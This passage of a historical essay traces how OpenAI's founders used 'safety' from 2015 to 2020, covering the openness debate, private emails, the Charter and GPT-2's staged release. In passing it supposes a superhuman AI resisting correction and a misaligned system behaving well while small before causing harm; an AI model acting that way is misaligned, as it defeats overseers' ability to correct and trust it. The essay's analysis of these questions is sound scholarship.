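Altman gave much the same guarantee when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Musk for the launch. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of "just Google". He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Other people would not have to share what they built on it.

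Levy then asked whether this would empower "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and can act together to contain the bad ones. In the same way, he expected a large number of AIs to "stop the occasional bad actors", and he found this more plausible than one overwhelmingly powerful AI keeping everyone safe. If that one AI went wrong, or Dr. Evil got hold of it, he said, nothing could counteract it.

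Altman was offering one remedy for three dangers, since his answer covers a monopoly, a criminal and a malfunctioning machine. Written out in full, the argument needs these premises:

1. Many people and organisations hold AI systems of roughly equal strength.
2. Most of the holders mean well.
3. Each system does what its holder wants.
4. The holders notice a dangerous system in time and act against it together.
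5. Equal strength is enough to stop it, so attack is no easier than defence.

If all five premises are true, no criminal or faulty machine can overpower everyone else. Publishing research and code directly supports only the one about equal strength.

It does support that one, and a small model in a footnote to Bostrom's paper on openness shows why. Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at a rate *r* per year. A researcher working alone for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers finds each idea with the higher probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find all *k*.

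With *ry* = 0.1, a group of ten researchers is about 6.6 times as likely to finish as a single researcher if only one idea is missing, and about 13,000 times as likely if both work in secret and each must find five ideas on its own. Secrecy therefore gives a large company like Google an enormous advantage, and publication removes most of it. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it captures what was sound in the founders' reasoning. In the model, publication helps a small careless group as much as a small careful one.

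Altman made the argument look stronger by comparing many AIs with a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else". A fairer comparison would have been with a handful of careful labs that kept their code private. Gizmodo mocked him for repeating the American gun lobby's claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. A gun is much better at shooting someone than at stopping a bullet, and Altman's argument fails if AI is also much better at attack than defense.

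### If one system pulls ahead

Alexander published the best-known objection on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after the launch. In *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), he imagined that people in the 1920s had foreseen the atomic bomb and feared that one country would monopolise it. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Ford Model T and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but the bomb tends to blow up half the planet when someone assembles it slightly wrong, and everyone is dead within a week.

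He thought Levy and the founders were wrong to focus on Dr. Evil. If Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody could control one. He imagined two researchers instead. Dr. Good tests an AI until she is confident in it, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which she might get if the best scientists join her, and she loses it if she publishes her work before she has finished testing.

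How much this matters depends on the speed of takeoff. Alexander granted that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, there will be many systems of similar strength, and OpenAI's model then makes the most sense. In a hard takeoff, an AI might be as clever as a cow on 1 January and be building a ring around the sun on 1 February. If a system's capability doubles every year, a rival that starts with the same code two weeks later is about 3% behind and could help to restrain the leader. If capability doubles every two days, the same delay leaves the rival 128 times weaker, too weak to restrain the leader despite having identical code.

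Alexander's evidence for a hard takeoff came from evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suspected that the hard engineering is in getting to the level of a cow, and that a programmer might then only need to simulate more neurons. This makes a hard takeoff conceivable but is weak evidence that one will happen, since a company would have to buy more computers to simulate more neurons. In the decade after he wrote, AI improved over years rather than weeks, with several labs at similar levels. That fits a slow takeoff better, though it doesn't show how fast AI would go from human level to superintelligence.

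He also objected to the premise that each system does what its holder wants. He pointed out that Google Maps still sometimes directs people off a cliff, even though its task is simple and its engineers are excellent. Google can correct it, but a machine more powerful than its makers might resist correction. He argued that testing a system while it was only as intelligent as a cow would not be enough, because a superhuman system has many more ways to cause trouble. If nobody can control these systems, giving one to everybody makes the problem worse.

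Alexander also asked what the founders were so afraid of. He argued that a person with AI could overpower the United States only by growing strong too quickly for the government to react. If AI cannot grow that fast, openness is unnecessary, because the government can regulate the person or break up the company. If it can, which is called a hard takeoff, openness is dangerous, because publishing research also gives the technology to people who would misuse it.

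The dilemma is clever, but it assumes that the government will act as a check on power. The power sense of "safety" includes the fear that a state will misuse AI, or that a company will gain control slowly with the government's approval. Alexander was also unusually relaxed about a company taking control. "So Google takes over the world? Fine," he wrote, and he wondered whether Larry Page would be any worse than existing rulers. This was unlikely to reassure Musk, who had heard Page look forward to digital minds replacing humans. Alexander and the founders fundamentally disagreed about how much worse extinction would be than rule by a company. He thought it would be far worse, and anyone who agrees will find it hard to accept much extra risk of misalignment in order to spread power more widely.

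Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, defended open AI in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. On the speed of takeoff, he emphasised how much computing power the first human-level AI would require. This requirement weakens Alexander's story, in which Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and puts them in "his supercomputer", because few people have one. However, the owners are mostly the large companies and governments that OpenAI meant to keep in check.

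### If attack is easier than defence

Even with a slow takeoff, the argument would fail if destruction turned out to be cheaper than protection. Bostrom, whose paper first appeared as a technical report in 2016, gave the example of an engineered microorganism that is inexpensive to make but prohibitively costly to defend against. If many independent actors could make it, he expected that someone would eventually release it, whether by accident, as blackmail or in a war. The same might be true of cyberattacks, drones or a weapon not yet invented.

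Suppose each actor who can make the organism has a one in a thousand chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of a release that year is about 1% with ten such actors and about 63% with a thousand. It hardly helps that almost all of them mean well, as Altman assumed, because the other 999 cannot undo a release by one. Human societies contain their bad members partly because one person with ordinary weapons can do only limited harm.

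Bostrom was also unconvinced that several AIs would restrain one another, partly because they might interact in ways nobody had predicted. Even simple trading programs caused a sudden collapse in American share prices in the Flash Crash of 2010. And if a balance between AIs did make people safer, he thought a single developer might be better placed to build them, since it could make sure they were equally capable. OpenAI had concluded the opposite, and relying on a single developer would revive its founders' worries about who ran it.

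In the paper, he thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, the three founders of DeepMind, for comments and discussion, but he didn't thank any founder of OpenAI. His arguments don't depend on who read the drafts.

Not everyone who worried about AI sided with the critics of openness. In August 2016 the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed about openness both inside and outside the safety community. She thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

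### Sutskever's answer

The criticism reached OpenAI's founders on 2 January 2016. An acquaintance of Musk's, whose name is redacted in the released copy, wrote to him about the interviews in which he and Altman had praised open-source AI. The acquaintance said that openness was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger, and that Alexander had criticized it well. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later.

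He began by restating Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if "a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one", then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He didn't dispute it. He didn't repeat Altman's reply to Levy that many good AIs would stop the bad one, presumably because that reply fails if both conditions hold.

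In this email, Sutskever wrote about a safe AI, using "safe" to describe the machine itself, whereas Altman's messages from 2015 had described a safe future and the safety of humanity. Sutskever was using the word in the misalignment sense, the first time a founder did so in their released emails.

Sutskever then concluded that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He no longer attached the two conditions, and expected OpenAI to become less open whether or not a hard takeoff came to look likely. He ended by saying that "open" referred to sharing the fruits of AI, and that OpenAI could keep the science to itself.

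Sharing the fruits was a much smaller promise than the founders had made in public. OpenAI would decide what counted as a benefit and who received it, and could later change those decisions. Under the new definition, OpenAI could become the single powerful entity that Altman had warned Levy about, as long as it shared the benefits.

There is still a respectable case for the change. Bostrom thought that early research would probably spread anyway before AI became dangerous, so a lab could publish at first and stop later with little loss of safety. Sharing benefits can also slow a race, because developers who expect to gain even if a rival wins have less reason to neglect safety. But he noted that if a lab can reverse its openness, "it cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits" of advanced AI, so rivals would have to trust OpenAI to share them.

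Musk's whole reply, five minutes later, was "Yup". Neither he nor Sutskever mentioned that the founders might owe the public a correction.

### One mind to rule the world

Seven weeks later, on 19 February, Musk wrote about DeepMind as a competitor that OpenAI had to beat. He guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented researchers would notice it.

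Two days later, Brockman asked Musk how much to pay new recruits. The standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, and Google could pay far more. Musk told him to go higher. Without the best people in the world, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

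Musk's email combined the race and power senses of safety. He named domination as the harm that would follow if the wrong lab won, which Altman's first message to him had not done. He did not suggest that DeepMind was careless about misalignment, a charge that would have been hard to make against a lab Legg had co-founded. His remedy was to win the race, and openness mattered to it only as a way to attract staff.

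*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post on an online forum, argued that DeepMind was more dangerous with a credible competitor close behind than it had been on its own. By sharing results, OpenAI also made it easier for others to catch up, some of whom might not care about safety at all. Musk's emails don't show how DeepMind reacted, but they do show that the competition put pressure on OpenAI. He wanted to imbue the company with "a high sense of urgency", which makes people less likely to spend an extra six months on testing.

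Alexander had suspected something like this in December. He had heard that several teams were moving faster than anyone expected, and he guessed that OpenAI was an "act of desperation" by careful people who needed a way to get ahead. If so, openness was a way to win over academics and programmers. Sutskever's email defending openness "for recruitment purposes" suggests that Alexander was at least partly right.

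### What the founders told the public

Anyone who compares the launch interview with Sutskever's email could fairly ask whether the founders misled people. The best evidence in their defence is an email Brockman sent Musk on 21 March 2016. It contained a draft answer to a fact checker at Wired, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". Brockman wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term OpenAI might do better to delay sharing "a potentially dangerous technology", though it would still give away all the benefits.

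This is Sutskever's redefinition, reworded for a journalist. Brockman softened it by writing of what "might" be better and of a delay, whereas Sutskever had expected OpenAI to become less open. Brockman also left out recruitment. Musk's reply, "Sounds good", is better evidence of his consent than "Yup", because this time he was approving an explicit answer to a direct question.

The fact checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. Brockman called extending individual human wills "the most promising path", because many agents with about the same capabilities could restrain a bad actor, though he added that OpenAI didn't have all the answers. His two answers don't fit together well, because if OpenAI holds back its most dangerous technology, the other agents will not have about the same capabilities.

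OpenAI eventually put the exception on its mission page. In an undated version of the page, which still listed Musk among the sponsors, OpenAI said that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In the mission statement in its tax return for 2016, OpenAI promised to distribute the benefits of AI, whereas in the launch post it had promised to distribute AI itself.

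The launch post was not deceptive. A careful reader could have noticed the word "safely" and that the post only encouraged publication, and could later have noticed the mission page. Altman's answer to Levy is harder to defend. He said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Six months earlier, he had told Musk that they would have to discuss what to open-source, and three weeks earlier, he had proposed that the board control dangerous releases. He may have been speaking loosely in an interview, but his answer was the most quotable promise of the launch, and it contradicted a plan he had written down himself.

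The most important omission was about timing. OpenAI did intend to publish in its first years, when its systems were too weak for anyone to rule the world with them. But Altman's argument to Levy was about AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Sutskever expected the company to be less open at that stage. In April 2016, when The New York Times asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of his fears, he still wrote that people should ensure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

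## 2017 to 2019: Safety becomes a reason to withhold

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars. On 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk a list of four things OpenAI had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to produce the best AI results every year, expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, hire many more people, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". None of the four concerned how to make an AGI safe. This is the race sense of safety, in which the AGI would be safe because OpenAI had built it. OpenAI released the email in 2024 in response to Musk's lawsuit.

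Nine days later, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and outlined a path for OpenAI to become a for-profit company in 2018 and a "government project" at some unknown date. In 2015 the founders had wanted to spread AI so that no one company could keep it to itself. Now Musk worried that China would obtain OpenAI's work, which makes sense only if OpenAI had something to keep from other people.

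### A founder as the danger

The founders then spent six weeks negotiating over who would run the for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to twelve people, or to sixteen if it might end up "deciding the fate of the world". He would appoint a quarter of a sixteen-member board.

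A week later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email, signed by himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms but had realised the day before that this was a mistake. The terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge.

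Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, and Sutskever argued that, for the same reason, the founders should not set up a company that would let Musk make himself a dictator if he wanted to. Sutskever was applying the power sense of safety to Musk, who had done more than any other founder to promote it.

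The argument assumes only that Musk could change his mind, not that he was a bad man. Musk had evidently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever replied that once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it, so a resignation would no longer restrain whoever was left in charge. The same reasoning counts against Musk's promise to dilute his control later, because he would have the strongest reason to break it when AGI was near.

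The two men were almost as critical of themselves. They admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

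Musk answered nine minutes later. "Discussions are over," he wrote, and he refused to keep funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. He could have defended his terms by arguing that somebody has to control a company at the start, that his share of the board would have shrunk, and that Google would probably win otherwise. He made none of these arguments and did not mention dictatorship.

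OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but evidence from Musk's side supports its account of this quarrel. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk's wealth manager that September that Brockman and Sutskever would not give way on control. However stupid that might seem, she wrote, "they are holding firm on it". Lopatto (2026) reported the email from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Altman testified there that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

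Sutskever objected to one dictator but did not say how many people should share control. He wrote that the founders could find "some other structure" but did not describe it. Four men were deciding among themselves who should govern a technology they expected to shape everyone's future, and nothing in the email suggests they wanted to consult anyone else.

### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

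On 31 January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening with a plan to expand. In it he called "the moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and said that to keep it OpenAI had to put more effort into the "safety/control problem", since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that living under communism would be better than dying in a nuclear war. He explained that OpenAI wanted to build safe AGI, but not if that meant a "down-to-the-wire race" that might end in catastrophe.

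Brockman was ranking the dangers, which OpenAI's founders seldom did. If losing to a rival is better than extinction, then misalignment is worse than concentrated power, and a lab should give up the race before taking a serious risk with a machine it cannot control. Scott Alexander had argued much the same in 2015, when he said he could live with Google taking over the world. Musk may not have been reassured by the slogan, since he had called a possible DeepMind victory "really bad news".

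The email was also competitive. Brockman called the moral high ground a tool and contrasted OpenAI's safety work with the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. He believed OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That estimate was far too optimistic, and it made the choice between speed and caution look easier than it was.

Musk left the board three weeks later. On 20 February he held a farewell meeting with the staff, and by OpenAI's account he told them to go ahead and raise billions of dollars a year while he pursued advanced AI at Tesla. Joshua Achiam, who had arrived as an intern the previous September, described the meeting to a jury in May 2026, when he was OpenAI's "chief futurist".

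Achiam testified that Musk wanted to move faster because he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind. Musk feared that another company would reach AGI first and might misuse it, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Several people on the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam called a race for AGI an "unsafe proposition", according to Local News Matters. He argued that it would be reckless to create AGI without first making sure it was safe, because people knew so little about it. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", Achiam said in testimony recorded by Lopatto. At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

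Musk and Achiam were both arguing from safety, but Musk worried about who would build AGI first, while Achiam worried that someone would build it before anyone understood it. Achiam's standard was also stricter than the one Legg had set at DeepMind, since Legg doubted that anybody could make AGI safe before knowing how it would work.

The objection also applied to Achiam's own employer. Sutskever's list from the previous July was a plan for winning a race, and OpenAI's founders had started the lab in 2015 so that someone other than Google would win it. Achiam could rightly answer that a third competitor made matters worse, but OpenAI had entered the race as the second.

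His testimony has obvious weaknesses, since he was recalling an argument from eight years earlier and testifying on behalf of a company in which he admitted he had held more than $10 million of equity. But Brockman's email shows that OpenAI's leaders were using similar language about a reckless race three weeks before the meeting, and they soon put some of it on the company's website.

### The Charter, heading by heading

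OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The one-page document has a short introduction and four headings, most followed by two or three sentences of promises.

| Heading | Main commitment | Sense of "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | Use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Power |
| Long-term safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and help a careful rival that gets close first | Misalignment, with a promise about the race |
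| Technical leadership | Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Race |
| Cooperative orientation | Work with other institutions, and publish less as "safety and security concerns" grow | Release |

The Charter's first heading is about distributing the benefits of AI, whereas in 2015 OpenAI had promised to distribute AI itself. The word "unduly" allows for some concentration of power, and the Charter has no test for how much is too much. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Courts can usually enforce a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in somebody else's interest, but the Charter does not name anyone who could hold OpenAI to this one.

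Under the Charter's second heading, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise turned Brockman's preference for losing over a close race into a commitment. As an example of when the promise would apply, OpenAI suggested a project with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

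The strength of the promise depended on who would judge whether its conditions had been met. OpenAI kept that decision for itself and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". In 2018 the lab most likely to benefit was DeepMind, but seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had accused its leader of being someone who might become an AGI dictator. DeepMind was safety-conscious by most standards, but if "value-aligned" meant sharing OpenAI's views about power, OpenAI could always have decided that DeepMind didn't qualify.

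The promise applied only if OpenAI was behind. It did not commit the company to slow down if it was ahead, or to accept help from anyone else. If OpenAI kept the promise, two of the leading labs would become one project with no close rival. This would be roughly the single team that Hassabis had wanted, and it would concentrate power in the same way, so keeping this promise could break one under the first heading.

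Under the third heading, OpenAI argued that to be effective at addressing AGI's effect on society it had to be "on the cutting edge", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is a milder claim than Musk's, since a lab doesn't have to win, only to be close enough to the front for governments and other developers to take notice. The claim is plausible, because people who build the most capable systems tend to be listened to, but OpenAI gave no evidence for it. Each additional lab at the front also adds to the competition that OpenAI had worried about under the previous heading.

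OpenAI used the Charter's fourth heading to say publicly what Sutskever had told the founders privately in January 2016, that it would share less of its science as AI advanced. The Charter uses the word "open" only in the company's name. OpenAI still published most of its research at the time, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

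In 2016, Sutskever had worried that someone would build an unsafe superintelligence. The sentence in the Charter left this out and referred only to "concerns", which could include a machine beyond anyone's control or a stolen password.

OpenAI did not rank the Charter's four headings, and they could conflict. If a careless lab was about to overtake OpenAI, the third heading, on technical leadership, was a reason to speed up, while the second, on long-term safety, was a reason to worry about doing so. If withholding research left a handful of companies with all the know-how, the fourth heading, on cooperation, conflicted with the first, on broadly distributed benefits. Brockman had told Musk in January which danger he thought was worst, but the Charter did not include his answer. A document meant to last until AGI perhaps had to stay flexible, but this flexibility let OpenAI defend almost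 any decision by quoting one line of it.

### A model that wrote fake news

OpenAI quoted the line about publishing less ten months later, when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and had trained on 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more, but it was unreliable by later standards. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

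OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

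OpenAI said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to withhold the model, and it knew that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what such systems might do.

In February OpenAI said it would discuss its release strategy again in six months, without saying that it would ever release the full model. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it decided to publish a larger version and explained that it would release the family of models gradually so that people could assess each one before the next. Its final report describes staged release as the policy it had adopted in February, which makes the plan sound more settled than it was.

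| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Share of the full model | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | 8% | Lets researchers experiment at low risk |
| 355 million | May | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
| 774 million | August | 50% | Useful applications, and little evidence of misuse |
| 1.5 billion | November | 100% | Only slightly more convincing than the previous size, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

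OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later restated them.

### Watching for misuse

While it held back the larger GPT-2 models, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier had few skills and little money. The middle tier could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. The highest tier was well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state.

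Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, but no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code or using the model on a large scale. The discussion had declined by the middle of May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought it had been prompted by press coverage of the announcement, in which OpenAI had warned of misuse. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2's successor, confirmed that such discussions rose and fell with media attention, and still reported no successful misuse by these groups.

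Forum posts are weak evidence about the most dangerous tier, because professional hackers don't usually plan in public. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) therefore doubted that OpenAI's monitoring was reliable. Solaiman and colleagues accepted the point. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote much effort to fighting groups in this tier, and that they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They also expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers. The delay could stop only people who would misuse a finished model but could not train their own, and in 2019 OpenAI found hardly anyone who was both willing and competent to do so.

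Outside researchers tested GPT-2 under legal agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, but a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In August, OpenAI wrote that results like this made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. The same post announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

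By November, Cornell researchers had measured the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

The comparison is partly reasonable, since a propagandist who already has the 774-million-parameter version gains little from the full one. But he has that version because OpenAI released it in August. If a lab always compares its next model with the last one it released, each step can look small even when the total change is large. Staged release gives a lab time to notice harm, but it stops a release only if the harm appears quickly and in public.

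Two of the findings should have worried OpenAI more. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. Machine-written text was also hard to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

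A rough calculation shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 written by people, so more than four in five of the flagged posts would be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

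OpenAI released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other organisations had released larger models since August, so continuing to withhold this one would have done little to prevent misuse. The company said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

### Publicity, or a break with open science?

Academics in the field reacted mostly negatively to the decision, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019, *The tension between openness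 and prudence in responsible AI research*).

The announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, and the section explaining why the model was too risky to release ended with an invitation to apply for a job. OpenAI had used its openness to recruit in 2016, and now it was using its caution the same way. It probably wanted the attention, but it probably also believed in the risk, since a company that only wanted publicity had no need to spend nine months negotiating agreements with universities and writing reports on its own uncertainty.

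Critics had a stronger case when they questioned whether the delay worked. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs that month, partly to prove that it was possible. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because the best tool for spotting a model's text is the model itself.

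OpenAI had tried to reduce that problem in May by publishing 250,000 text samples from each size of model. But when it released the full model, one reason it gave was to help people detect GPT-2's output, which was Cohen's argument.

In an interview for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Gokaslan compared the decision with how security researchers handle software flaws. He said they commonly wait about a month before publishing, not most of a year. A software company can use that month to repair its program, but nobody could fix readers' tendency to believe what they read. Solaiman and colleagues could only hope that the public would learn "to mistrust everything they read a little more".

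Supporters of OpenAI's staged release valued the example it set more than the delay itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable path for AI research. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Some labs had already followed OpenAI's example, including the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which staged the release of its own fake-news generator, Grover, although its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

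The open-science objection to withholding research was partly about concentrated power. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that less openness could give "a few wealthy research groups and nations" disproportionate control over AI, and that labs might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) made a similar point about companies that suppress findings in the name of responsible release. OpenAI's founders had feared this kind of company in 2015. Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that AI researchers had never been as open as they thought. Few of them published complete, working systems, often for commercial reasons. Google already reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it, so OpenAI was unusual mainly in announcing what it withheld.

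### From superintelligence to spam

OpenAI's concern about GPT-2 was safety in the release sense: fraudsters and propagandists could use the model, working as intended, to do harm. GPT-2 had no goals to speak of and did not threaten anyone's ability to control AI. Yet the Charter sentence OpenAI cited came from a document about AGI, and Sutskever's original reason for secrecy had been the risk of a hard takeoff.

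OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 uses the word "safety" only when quoting the Charter. In its own words, OpenAI wrote about "malicious applications" and "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It linked these to the safety concerns in the Charter by calling GPT-2 possibly "the early beginnings of such concerns", which it expected to grow. Readers could now see fake reviews and runaway superintelligence as early and late stages of the same safety problem.

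Dario Amodei wrote the announcement with six others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he had co-written three years earlier, focused on accidents and set security and policy aside as a different class of problem, but OpenAI was now applying the word "safety" to deliberate misuse.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended withholding as practice for more dangerous research. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and where there were none, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". By this reasoning, it is better to find out while handling a mediocre text generator that legal agreements take months to negotiate and that labs don't know whom to call at other labs. People who already took AI safety seriously seem to have found this kind of reasoning persuasive. *Ethics and Governance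 of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it a higher priority, were more likely to support reviewing research for ethical consequences before publication.

GPT-2's staged release taught OpenAI little about the hardest part of handling a superintelligence, which is making sure it pursues the goals its makers intended. OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages because a small version did little harm and people had time to react to it. A misaligned superintelligence might do its damage before any release, and a small version might behave perfectly well. What OpenAI learned about forums, detectors and partners was mainly useful for preventing misuse.

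The experiment also reversed the founders' first argument for openness. In 2015 Altman had told Steven Levy that giving many people access to AI would protect against the occasional bad actor. By 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people would do with that access. Solaiman and colleagues expected misusing a language model to require less skill over time. They called an easy-to-use public service that would let unskilled people produce synthetic text on a large scale "a substantial threat", and said it was hard to predict when one would appear.

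## 2020 to 2023: Anthropic and the case for careful labs at the frontier

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, vice-president of safety and policy, left too, and they started Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine more OpenAI employees who joined them, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the number at around twelve. The group included many of the people who had trained GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2.

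Amodei has explained the split in several ways. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he described a group inside OpenAI who believed that AI would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give a model good values. They trusted one another and wanted to work together. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the disagreement was about how to commercialise AI, and that people were wrong to attribute the split to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or a dislike of selling AI. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He was blunter in July 2025, when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be honest and sincere, and that people who work for leaders who aren't are contributing to something bad.

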